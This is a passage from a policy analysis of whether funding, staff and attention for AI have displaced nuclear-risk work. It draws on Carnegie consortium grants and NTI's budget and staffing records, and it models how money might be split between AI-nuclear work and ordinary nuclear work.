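The nuclear field also benefited. The Federation of American Scientists commissioned background papers for the event from two nuclear specialists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Democratic senator and a Republican congressman also contributed, and a roundtable on warhead limits might have had more trouble attracting both.

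An additional grant can still reduce an organization's nuclear funding if its other donors respond by giving less, for example because a nuclear foundation decides that a poorer group needs its help more. There is no sign that this has happened to FAS. In October 2025, while the project with the institute was under way, Carnegie Corporation gave FAS and a British partner $500,000 to study how new technologies threaten mobile missile launchers and submarines. One grant is weak evidence, though, because we don't know what Carnegie would have given if FAS had no AI donors.

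Nuclear donors pay little toward overheads, so additional money is worth more than its size suggests. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), for a joint fund with other donors, lists overhead limits of 15 percent for Carnegie and 10 percent, with some exceptions, for Longview. A $500,000 grant from Carnegie would contribute at most $75,000 to rent, accounting and management. An AI donor that paid a larger share of these costs could free some core support for nuclear staff.

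Some donors who care about AI may also pay for ordinary nuclear work through funds that cover several risks. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says its program on global catastrophic risks took in $10.8 million in 2025. That was a 277 percent increase, which implies about $3 million in 2024. The program emphasizes keeping communication open between rival powers when official diplomacy stalls. Not all of the money goes to nuclear work, but a donor who gave because of AI could be paying for talks on nuclear crises.

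### When a nuclear donor pays for AI work

Replacement is more likely when a foundation has a fixed nuclear budget and spends part of it on AI. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers is a good test because it has published its grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York set it up in April 2025 with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding group PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. They pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025).

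Members read the same applications but decide separately what to fund, and they can match one another's money. Persbo and Seyle think this arrangement will attract donors by letting them compare proposals and share what they learn. Both have an interest in its success, since Open Nuclear Network belongs to PAX sapiens, where Seyle manages the grantmaking.

Any grant the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers made for AI work almost certainly took money from another nuclear project, because demand far exceeded the money available. The consortium received nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 winners, which shared $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy says the promising proposals added up to more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8 percent of them by value.

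But AI received little of it. None of the 12 project titles mentions AI, even though the founders had named it as a theme. Perry World House won $385,000 for a project on US-China competition and emerging technologies, which probably includes AI. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, won $450,000 for a simulation that uses AI only as a tool, to model how crises escalate. Together these two grants make up 15 percent of the money. Three projects on nuclear weapons in space received 25 percent, so space is more likely than AI to have crowded out older subjects in this round.

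Carnegie Corporation of New York also makes nuclear grants outside the consortium. In January 2025 it asked for proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risk, and it chose seven projects, according to its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025). Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists 20 more grants, including its share of eight consortium projects. The table sorts all 27 grants by the role AI has in their short descriptions.

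| Subject of the grant | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and nuclear weapons | $0.90 million | 8% |
| New technologies in general, possibly including AI | $2.00 million | 17% |
| AI as a tool for modeling crises | $0.45 million | 4% |
| No apparent connection to AI | $8.09 million | 71% |

The two grants in the first row went to the Arms Control Association's project on AI in nuclear operations and to the Institute for Security and Technology's training program. The second row is the most uncertain. It includes the FAS study of mobile launchers, which could turn out to be mostly about AI or mostly about drones and satellites. So AI-nuclear work received between 8 and 25 percent of this money.

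Almost all of this is still nuclear work. If Carnegie had not offered money for new technologies, the Arms Control Association might have applied for a grant to study a replacement for New START instead, but the amount of nuclear work would have been about the same.

Some money leaves nuclear organizations this way. The Arms Control Association shares its $500,000 grant with two partners, including the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. If the center receives a third, about $167,000 of a nuclear donor's money will pay AI specialists. They may contribute knowledge the association lacks, but they will not be available to work on warhead verification when the grant ends.

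Carnegie's spending on new technologies replaces other nuclear work only if its nuclear budget would have been the same without that theme. The available figures don't show whether the theme enlarged the budget. Its nuclear grants came to about $10 million a year in 2014 and about $8 million in 2020. The grants in the table total $11.4 million, but this can't be compared directly with the annual figures because at least some of the grants run for two years, and Carnegie may have made other nuclear grants in the same period.

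The consortium was openly trying to enlarge its pool of donors. Louise Richardson, Carnegie's president, said she hoped to attract donors concerned about emerging technologies as well as traditional supporters of peace work. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear program, spoke of a possible "new wave of philanthropic interest."

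The AI theme helps other nuclear subjects if it brings in more money than AI projects take out. In the first round, the two projects connected to AI received $835,000. If the theme attracted an extra $1.5 million for nuclear work, for example, other nuclear projects would gain $665,000, but if it attracted nothing extra, they would lose $835,000. The second possibility is realistic, because Longview and PAX sapiens already had nuclear programs and might have joined a consortium that never mentioned AI. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, joined later and has also worked on nuclear dangers.

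AI has since become less prominent in the consortium's plans. In the 2025 call, one of five focus areas was devoted to technologies such as AI and space. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) has three focus areas. One is devoted to verification and monitoring, and AI appears only in a list of subjects within another. The consortium expected to announce its grant decisions in late fall or winter 2026, and these will be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of the call.

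### When a donor chooses AI instead of nuclear weapons

The nuclear field would lose most if a large donor closed its nuclear program and moved the money to AI. None of the major funders that left the field clearly did this. The W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved, Ford turned to domestic social justice and education, Hewlett had planned a short-term initiative, and MacArthur had stopped believing it could reach its goal.

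Open Philanthropy comes closest to having replaced nuclear funding with AI funding, but it never had a large nuclear program to close, so the field lost a possible donor rather than an existing one. When it reviewed the field in about 2015, it found the biggest gaps in advocacy and in policy work outside the United States. After MacArthur left, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, so it did not replace MacArthur's funding.

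Open Philanthropy's choice to favor AI may have cost nuclear work more than all the AI grants in Carnegie's two announcements. Replacing MacArthur's funding would have taken about $15 million a year, while the Carnegie grants total at most $2.9 million. But the AI programs at nuclear organizations did not cause that choice. Open Philanthropy was comparing whole fields, and it could have preferred AI even if no nuclear think tank had worked on it. Once a donor has made that choice, an AI program is one of the few ways a nuclear organization can still get money from it.

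NTI may have done something like this. In its report on 2025, NTI (2026) thanks Coefficient Giving and other new and long-standing donors but doesn't say what each gift was for. Coefficient has reason to support NTI's work on biological threats or AI. Longterm Wiki's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* records a $1.25 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2021 for reducing biological risks, although the wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check. The thank-you is therefore poor evidence that Coefficient has returned to nuclear work.

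Nuclear philanthropy is so small that donors with new fortunes could quickly change how much money the field receives. Funding the rest of the promising proposals from the consortium's first round would cost about $63 million. That is more than foundations gave the whole field in a typical year, but modest for someone who has become very rich from AI. The FTX collapse shows the risk of counting on such money before it arrives. Organizations that had planned around Longview's expected $10 million a year would have had to find it elsewhere within months.

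Toma argues that large, flexible grants lasting several years let organizations attract talented people and take risks, which small restricted grants do not. She also thinks some groups should merge or close, because a donor can keep a weak one on "philanthropic life-support" for years without giving it enough to do good work. If she is right, a new donor who supported every struggling nuclear group might achieve less than one who chose a few. But she warns donors who are excited about emerging technologies to look first at the field's existing experts and projects, since rebuilding a field from nothing is much harder than keeping one.

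## Whether staff and spending have moved from nuclear work to AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offers the best evidence on whether AI has displaced nuclear work, because it publishes its spending by program and, for some years, the names and titles of its staff. Its spending on nuclear programs fell by almost half between 2019 and 2022, adjusted for inflation, but NTI had no separate AI program then. Nuclear spending has grown since it started one in 2024. There is less evidence on other organizations.

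### NTI's accounts for 2025

NTI spent $23.2 million in 2025, divided as follows.

| Spending line | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two nuclear programs | $6,835,407 | 29% |
| Biology program | $4,848,646 | 21% |
| Communications and public education | $4,132,924 | 18% |
| Management and general | $4,088,960 | 18% |
| Fundraising | $1,614,257 | 7% |
| FutureSafe (AI and emerging technology) | $851,168 | 4% |
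| Government relations | $579,613 | 2% |
| Other programs | $238,169 | 1% |

The two nuclear programs received about eight dollars for every dollar that went to FutureSafe. One covers nuclear policy, including the risk that states use their weapons, and the other covers the security of nuclear materials.

The table understates NTI's AI work because other programs do some of it. In 2025 the biology staff ran an exercise in Munich about extremists who use AI to engineer a virus, and started a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for illicit bioweapons work. On the nuclear side, NTI plans a dialogue with a Shanghai institute on how AI affects nuclear risks between the United States and China.

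If AI took up half of the biology program and a tenth of the nuclear ones, it would account for about $4 million, or 17 percent of NTI's spending. But most of the additional AI work would have displaced other biology work, and the AI work in the nuclear programs would still be nuclear work.

The table probably also understates nuclear work. NTI advised the makers of *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a single nuclear missile fired at the United States, and persuaded more than 50 cultural figures to sign a pledge to tell stories about nuclear danger. Much of the money for this probably came from the communications budget. FutureSafe also does some nuclear work.

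FutureSafe cost the nuclear programs at most about 11 percent of the $7.7 million they would have had in 2025 if they had received its entire budget. This estimate assumes that no donor gave money specifically for AI, which is unlikely. The loss could be zero, although the calculation leaves out the time NTI's leaders spent on the new program.

### Nuclear spending since 2013

Identifying a trend requires figures from more than one year, and NTI's annual reports for 2017 through 2024 divide spending in similar ways. NTI's *2013-2014 Annual Report* adds a figure for 2013, but its single line for all nuclear work probably included technical staff whom later reports count separately.

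The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The second column of figures converts nuclear spending to 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index. The technology column shows a program called Scientific and Technical Affairs through 2023 and FutureSafe after that.

| Year | Nuclear | Nuclear, in 2025 dollars | Technology or AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9.1 | 12.6 | – | 0.6 |
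| 2017 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2019 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 2021 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

NTI's nuclear spending fell by $3.3 million between 2019 and 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The money did not go to its technology program, which lost more than half its budget over the same period. Its biology program also shrank. NTI's total spending fell from $24.5 million to $19.4 million, and the share of its revenue from individual donors fell from 32 percent to 2 percent.

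About two-thirds of the nuclear decline came from one program, International Fuel Cycle Strategies, which worked on spent fuel and on limiting the spread of sensitive nuclear technology. It spent $2.2 million in 2019 and was no longer listed in the accounts by 2022. Some of its work may have moved to the materials program, as at least one of its staff did, but that program also spent slightly less in 2022 than in 2019.

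Whether FutureSafe is an increase in technology work depends on which earlier year it is compared with. NTI's older Scientific and Technical Affairs program spent twice as much in 2018 and 2020 as FutureSafe did in 2025, and some of its work would now count as AI work or something close to it. In 2019 it worked with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, on software that searched millions of trade records for companies dealing illegally in nuclear goods. It also studied cyberattacks on nuclear weapons. NTI doesn't describe FutureSafe as a replacement, but the two programs have a good deal in common.

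NTI's biology program is a better test of whether a new program takes resources from an old one, because it grew much more. With a large grant from Open Philanthropy, NTI increased biology spending between 2017 and 2019 by $5.2 million, about six times FutureSafe's present budget. Nuclear spending rose by more than a third over the same period. Some of that rise may have come from moving work between budget lines, but nuclear and technology spending combined still rose by 28 percent. The nuclear share of NTI's budget fell from 42 to 34 percent, so a critic looking only at shares would have seen dilution even though nuclear spending was growing.

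This makes it less likely that a program of FutureSafe's size would do much damage to nuclear work. It doesn't prove that NTI's biology work was harmless, because nuclear spending fell soon afterward and NTI's leaders had a larger organization to run and raise money for.

At NTI, more money has gone to administration than to AI. Management costs rose by about $1.7 million after inflation between 2017 and 2025, twice FutureSafe's whole budget. Some of that increase presumably supported the nuclear staff, and a larger organization needs more accountants. But a director who wanted to restore a nuclear post could find more money in management than in the AI program.

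### The recovery since 2023

Nuclear spending rose by about 20 percent after inflation from 2023, the last year before FutureSafe, to 2025, but was still more than a third below its 2019 level.

Some of the increase may come from relabeling. In 2024 NTI had a separate $0.95 million line for Strategic Initiatives, which was staffed partly by people from the nuclear programs, but it had no such line in 2025. If the nuclear programs absorbed it, that would account for almost all of their growth between 2024 and 2025. Comparing 2025 with 2023 is more reliable because neither year had a separate line.

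The old technology program creates a similar problem, since much of its work was nuclear. Even if all of that program's spending counts as nuclear and none of FutureSafe's does, nuclear spending rose by about 13 percent after inflation between 2023 and 2025.

It is harder to tell how much of the new money went to nuclear power. In 2025 NTI was developing a web tool that compares 35 reactor designs for potential buyers, and the accounts have no separate line for this work. If NTI counts it under its nuclear programs, those programs may have grown without doing more about weapons. But some of the nuclear power work is also nonproliferation work. The tool rates reactors on security, and NTI campaigns against reprocessing spent fuel, which separates out plutonium that a state could use in bombs.

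### Turnover among NTI's nuclear staff

At the end of 2021, 13 people at NTI had job titles in its nuclear programs. Three years later, four of them still did, two were working on Strategic Initiatives, and seven were no longer on the staff list. NTI had added six people to the nuclear programs in the meantime, for a total of ten.

The drop from 13 to ten was less serious than it looks, because two of the 13 were away on temporary assignments in 2021 and the two people in Strategic Initiatives may still have been doing nuclear work.

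The replacements were often senior. By the end of 2023 NTI had filled four nuclear vacancies, three of them with people ranked senior director or above. The following year it lost some experience, when two senior program officers left and two program officers joined. One of those who left, James McKeon, appears to be the same person who wrote the guide to nuclear verification with Ankit Panda. If so, he stayed in the nuclear field after leaving NTI but spent some of his time on AI policy.

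None of the departing staff seems to have gone to FutureSafe. Nobody on NTI's list at the end of 2024 had a FutureSafe title. FutureSafe's leader, Dimitri Kusnezov, came from outside the nuclear programs. He had been the Energy Department's deputy under secretary for AI and technology and had served on NTI's science advisory group.

However, nuclear staff did contribute to FutureSafe's first study. Douglas Shaw and Isabelle Williams of Strategic Initiatives appear to have been its lead authors, and Williams was a senior director in the nuclear policy program a year before the 2024 staff list. A shift like this may not show up in the accounts, because her salary may have been recorded under another line. But she was still doing nuclear work, since the study was about threats to nuclear forces.

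NTI worked on AI and nuclear weapons long before it created FutureSafe. In 2018 it made Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, its first Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow, and she planned a study of how AI could affect nuclear threats. Hruby and M. Nina Miller completed a report on AI in nuclear weapons systems before Hruby left in July 2021 to become the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security.

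Other senior people left NTI for the government at about the same time. Corey Hinderstein, who ran the fuel cycle program, left later in 2021 to lead the Energy Department's nonproliferation work. Laura Holgate, who ran the materials program, became the US ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna soon afterward. These moves weakened NTI but gave the government people who knew the subject. Their timing also fits the disappearance of the fuel cycle program, although NTI gives no reason for it in its accounts.

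Robert Berls, NTI's senior adviser on Russia and Eurasia, died in 2021. No one on the 2023 or 2024 staff list has Russia in their title. Others at NTI have worked on the subject, and the organization still supports a network of young Russian, Ukrainian and Western professionals. But a specialist like him would be hard to replace quickly if the United States and Russia resumed talks on strategic forces.

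### FAS and smaller organizations

The bylines of the "Nuclear Notebook" give a rough idea of how many people at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) work on estimates of nuclear forces. The 2020 edition on China had two authors, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, the 2023 edition had three, and the 2026 edition had four. FAS was building up its AI work over the same period.

Bylines are an imperfect measure of staff numbers, because an organization may start to credit junior researchers it previously left unnamed. FAS might also have hired more nuclear analysts if its leaders had not been raising money for AI. Still, the team has kept up the China estimates and its contribution to the SIPRI yearbook, and Korda also co-wrote the proposal for satellite monitoring in 2025. If AI were taking nuclear analysts away, this work would probably show it, because so few people produce it.

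AI programs could do more damage to nuclear work at a smaller group. If the Arms Control Association moved one of its 13 employees to AI full time, that would be 8 percent of its staff, about twice FutureSafe's share of NTI's spending. Its current AI project keeps people within the nuclear field. Stand-alone AI work would be a much bigger risk, because an organization this small might lose its only specialist on a treaty or a country.

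Comparison with groups that have no AI program could help separate the effect of AI from that of a general shortage of money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington is one possibility, since its list of policy issues runs from missile defense to biological weapons but doesn't include AI. Its *Financials and Annual Reports* page has tax filings going back to 2010. But such filings are a better guide to an organization's size than to what its staff know. And if the center's spending rose while NTI's fell, the reason could be a campaign on the defense budget rather than AI.

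NTI before 2024 is in some ways a better comparison, since it had the same mission and many of the same donors but no separate AI program. Its nuclear spending still fell by almost half, so a decline that large can happen for reasons unrelated to an AI program. This doesn't show what would have happened after 2024 without FutureSafe.

### Specialists who moved to AI

The clearest case of a nuclear leader leaving for AI is Joan Rohlfing, who had worked at NTI since its founding and been its president since 2010. She left in June 2025 to start a company that will use AI to reduce nuclear risk. Four months earlier, she had led a delegation of former US officials to New Delhi to discuss safeguards against accidental nuclear use.

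NTI lost a great deal of experience when Rohlfing, its president and chief operating officer, left. Ernest Moniz, its chief executive, stepped down the same year. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, became president and chief executive. Carmen MacDougall, a senior vice president who had earlier led NTI's communications, became chief operating officer.

It is less clear that the nuclear field lost anything. Rohlfing's company is meant to use AI for nuclear work, and if it produces something useful, she may do more good there than at NTI. There is also no evidence that FutureSafe led her to leave, and an entrepreneur could have started the same company even if no think tank had opened an AI program.

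AI companies also need people who know which information about weapons is dangerous, but government specialists can sometimes help them without leaving their jobs. For example, Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones.

An AI company that hired nuclear specialists outright could pay them far more than a think tank could. But someone who can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help build a bomb may not know how to negotiate limits on missiles. Nonproliferation organizations would suffer most from losing people who can do both, and one or two departures could hurt a team of four. It is not known how many specialists have left for AI companies.

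### Other causes of lost expertise

The loss of training programs may be a bigger problem than competition from AI. Middlebury College announced in August 2025 that it would wind down its graduate programs at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, for financial reasons. The institute has trained many nonproliferation specialists and is home to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

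Between 2001 and 2020, NTI paid all or part of the cost of training more than 1,100 graduate assistants and undergraduate interns on the job at the center, or about 55 a year. Many of them presumably went on to other careers. The center is still active, but without the graduate programs it will have to find student assistants elsewhere. The hours that a few analysts have spent on AI studies are minor compared with losses on that scale.

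Training with Russians has been especially fragile. From 2015, NTI helped pay for up to three Russian students a year to take a nonproliferation degree run jointly by Monterey and two institutions in Moscow. These scholarships are not among the training activities in NTI's 2024 report. NTI doesn't give a reason, but the war in Ukraine is a much more plausible one than AI.

NTI took roughly 25 paid interns a year in 2020, had 13 in 2023 and took about 20 a year in 2024. These figures cover all its programs. The pandemic and the fall in NTI's income could easily explain the dip.

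Government jobs have become less secure as well. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed about 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads and helps secure nuclear material abroad, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. Being dismissed may lead specialists to look for other work even if they are reinstated. The end of treaty inspections also had causes other than AI, as did the staff turnover that the Stimson Center studied in the weapons complex.

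AI is documented as contributing to only a few of the losses at these organizations. These are Rohlfing's departure, probably some of Williams's time at NTI, and whatever time Korda and Eliana Johns gave to the FAS roundtable. All of these people kept working on nuclear risk, so none of these losses is a clear example of dilution. NTI's nuclear spending fell too early for its AI program to have caused the drop, and Middlebury gave a financial reason for its decision about Monterey.

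FutureSafe could still lead NTI to reduce its nuclear staff. Its spending grew by 58 percent in its second year, although its first year may not have been a full one. If it keeps growing while NTI's total budget stays flat, NTI will have to spend less on something else. The earliest sign would probably be NTI leaving a senior nuclear specialist's post vacant while it hires for AI.

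## How much AI work, and of what kind, the risk argument justifies

If AI makes every nuclear danger worse, removing one of those dangers does more good than it would have without AI, so calling AI a risk multiplier does not by itself favor AI work. An organization that can afford one more analyst still has to work out which job would reduce the total risk most.

### The multiplier arithmetic

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is R = B × M, where B is the risk without AI and M is the factor by which AI multiplies it. If B is 1 percent and M is 1.5, R is 1.5 percent. AI adds B × (M − 1), or half a percentage point.

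Ordinary nuclear work that cuts B by a tenth lowers R by 0.15 percentage points, to 1.35 percent. AI work that cuts the added part of M by a tenth lowers M to 1.45 and R by only 0.05 points. AI work would have to cut the added part by three-tenths to lower R as much as the ordinary work does.

Cutting B by a share s lowers the risk by s × B × M, while cutting M − 1 by a share t lowers it by t × B × (M − 1). The reductions are equal when t is M/(M − 1) times s. B cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on how likely nuclear war is.

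That is fortunate, because estimates of the likelihood vary widely. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters," people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. Five percent over 20 years is about 0.25 percent a year, a sixth of the risk in the example.

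Comparing equal cuts isn't enough to decide how to divide money, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Suppose that doubling the money for either kind of work would cut its part of the problem by the same percentage. If M is 1.5, the best split gives ordinary nuclear work three dollars for every dollar of AI work. At that split, an extra dollar raises spending on AI work by three times as large a percentage, which makes up for the smaller benefit of an equal cut in its part of the problem. The table shows the best split for other values of M.

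| Multiplier (M) | How many times as large a cut AI work must make | Best share of money for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 8% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40% |

Between 8 and 25 percent of Carnegie Corporation's recent nuclear grants went to AI-nuclear work. On the assumptions above, that share would be about right if AI raises nuclear risk by 10 to 50 percent. The same assumptions would never justify giving AI work more than half the money, however large M became.

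Nobody has measured M, and some specialists think it is small. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who direct Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, see little evidence that the past decade's new technology has significantly changed any state's nuclear strategy. But AI could make a false alarm more dangerous without any change in strategy.

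The survey provides indirect evidence about M. The median expert thought that an "AI risk assessment" policy would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent. If the policy reduces only the risk that AI adds, this answer implies that AI accounts for at least 20 percent of the total risk, so M is at least 1.25. The median superforecaster expected a 7 percent cut, which implies that M is at least 1.08. Both minimums could be too high if respondents expected the policy to help in other ways, for instance by getting hostile governments to talk.

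### What could reverse the result

AI work could be the better choice if it is neglected. If ordinary nuclear work received $30 million and AI-nuclear work $1 million, and M were 1.5, the next dollar would do ten times as much good in AI work under the same assumption about returns. AI-nuclear work was probably that neglected at some point, but that is hard to claim now that major nuclear funders list it among their interests.

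It could also be easier to influence. Williams and colleagues asked how likely governments were to adopt each of six policies, and how likely they would be if a nonprofit received $500 million to promote it. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption, without and with the money | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption, without and with the money |
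|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 15% | 10%, 18% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 15%, 30% | 10% | 7%, 10% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 20%, 30% | 7% | 9%, 12% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 10%, 20% | 3% | 4%, 5% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 6.5%, 10% | 5% | 5%, 7% |
| Signing a treaty to end production of weapons material | 9% | 5%, 6.5% | 3% | 5%, 9% |

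Multiplying the increase in a policy's chance of adoption by the policy's reduction in risk gives a rough estimate of what the money would achieve. Based on the experts' answers, it would reduce the risk by 3 percent if spent on fail-safe reviews, 2.5 percent if spent on the communications network, and 2 percent if spent on AI risk assessment. AI risk assessment also comes third based on the superforecasters' answers, at 0.2 percent, far behind the communications network at 1.2 percent. Multiplying medians is crude, but both groups also ranked AI risk assessment third of the six policies for funding.

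The respondents valued a good AI project less than the two best alternatives but more than two treaties that nuclear organizations have pursued for decades. A director who compared "AI" with "nuclear" as whole categories would miss this. The survey is a limited guide because most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, AI has advanced a lot since 2024, and $500 million is about ten times what foundations gave the whole field in a typical year.

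The respondents were also less worried than many specialists are about one prominent danger, that missile submarines will become easier to detect. Learning that this had happened would not have changed the median participant's forecast of catastrophe, though some participants would have raised theirs and others would have lowered it.

Perry World House gives two reasons to expect progress on AI. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could shape practices that will stay unsettled for years. Companies also developed much of the technology, so some testing standards are already public, and citing them in an agreement is easier than discussing a classified program. But these companies could also make an agreement less durable, and governments may want to keep their options open while still learning what AI can do.

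Diplomacy so far gives some support to both sides. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* reports that Britain and France adopted versions of the American commitment to human control, and that the United States then spent a couple of years getting a simpler statement from China. But if Singer is right that leaders never intended to let AI control a launch, these commitments removed little of the risk that AI adds.

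AI can also reduce nuclear risk, so M in the formula can fall below 1. NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings as one possible benefit. If better warning software lowered M to 0.95, the reduction in risk would be larger than all the risk AI adds. Militaries and their contractors would build such software, so a think tank could probably do no more than encourage them.

### Where the two kinds of work overlap

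The formula keeps B and M separate, but many projects affect both. A crisis hotline can help leaders sort out a false alarm whether a language model or a faulty sensor caused it. If a hotline cut both B and the part added by AI by a tenth, R would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3 percent.

In a background paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of MIT expects AI to speed up warhead design mainly for states with a lot of data from past explosions, above all the United States. China can afford the computing but has data from far fewer tests, so AI could help it advance very rapidly if it resumed full-scale testing. Campaigning against nuclear tests, one of the most traditional kinds of nuclear policy work, would therefore also limit what AI can do for Chinese weapons designers.

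Many survey respondents thought worries about AI and cyberattacks might motivate governments to carry out fail-safe reviews. Such a review could also find problems unrelated to AI, like a faulty procedure from the 1980s.

AI might also cause a kind of nuclear war that B doesn't count. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the dangers of a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One danger is that the race could lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks to keep a rival from pulling ahead. The risk of such a war would be a separate term added to the formula, not a multiplier of B. They also argue that a race would leave governments less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements. If they are right, some stand-alone AI work reduces nuclear risk, although a group that specializes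 in AI may be better at slowing the race than one that specializes in warheads.

### What nuclear specialists can do that AI groups cannot

Even when AI work is worth doing, a nuclear organization may be the wrong one to do it. It should look for work that AI groups would do badly or not at all.

Speakers at the February 2026 roundtable described such a gap as a "translation problem," according to the Federation of American Scientists. Policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them. AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations, command arrangements or decisions in a crisis well enough to anticipate how their systems would behave there.

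Long's paper shows why assessing the risk takes both AI and nuclear knowledge. An American president facing a nuclear decision has a reference binder known as the Black Book. The military could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then use software to predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend options with their pros and cons. Each step may be reasonable, but Long thinks each one probably adds risk. An AI specialist can estimate how often the software would be wrong, while a nuclear specialist is more likely to know what else the president would be looking at, who would be on the line and how few minutes there would be to notice a mistake.

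For this reason, the roundtable's participants wanted the government to test the whole team of people and software. They described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality would mean little. FAS also proposes a new review whenever a tool built for support work, such as logistics, starts to shift toward use in decisions.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no model or simulation can capture the whole command system during a real crisis, and describes exercises and wargames as crucial but insufficient. This makes people who have taken part in them more valuable, though many are serving or retired officers. Outside analysts have an advantage over AI groups here, but secrecy limits it.

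Nuclear specialists have less to offer when they try to apply the institutions of their field to AI. Participants at the roundtable doubted that governments could create an AI equivalent of the nonproliferation system. States built and kept control of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development. Several speakers also objected to the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, because the US government can't manage AI through secrecy and direct control.

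Ankit Panda's paper for the event explains a flaw in the common analogy between computing power and nuclear material. Only two isotopes of two elements are suitable fuel for a bomb, and inspectors can say roughly how much of either is dangerous. No one can set a comparable threshold for computing power, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, training methods and design.

Similarly, someone who knows what inspectors and diplomats need can define the verification problem for AI, but may not be able to invent the measurement that solves it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show in advance that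 an AI system will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role alongside arms control experts.

Failed analogies can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they often use the analogy to supply concepts, warn of mistakes or make bold proposals seem possible, none of which requires the two technologies to be very similar. One of the works discusses the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals won't accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. But 43 such works already exist, so another from a nuclear think tank might not add much.

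The history of crisis management may be more valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that no similar procedures exist for AI more advanced than people. Nuclear organizations know those procedures and often know the Russian and Chinese experts who would have to discuss new ones.

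### Applying this to the three kinds of AI work

AI-nuclear work has the strongest claim on a nuclear organization's time, especially when it requires detailed knowledge of nuclear operations. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a way to judge the hazards of AI in warning sensors and decision support. An AI group would struggle to write such a proposal without help from nuclear experts. A university can run another tournament between language models, which requires less nuclear knowledge. This suggests that a nuclear organization should be most reluctant to refuse AI-nuclear projects that need its expertise, though even some of those may not be better than work on a replacement for New START.

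An organization should use AI as a tool if it does the job better or more cheaply, whether or not the argument about multipliers holds. Long writes that the US agency for satellite intelligence already relies on machine learning to do much of its initial processing, because there are too many images for people to handle. A team of four analysts has the same problem. If software saved each of them one day a week, the team would gain the equivalent of 0.8 of a post, minus the time it spent checking the software.

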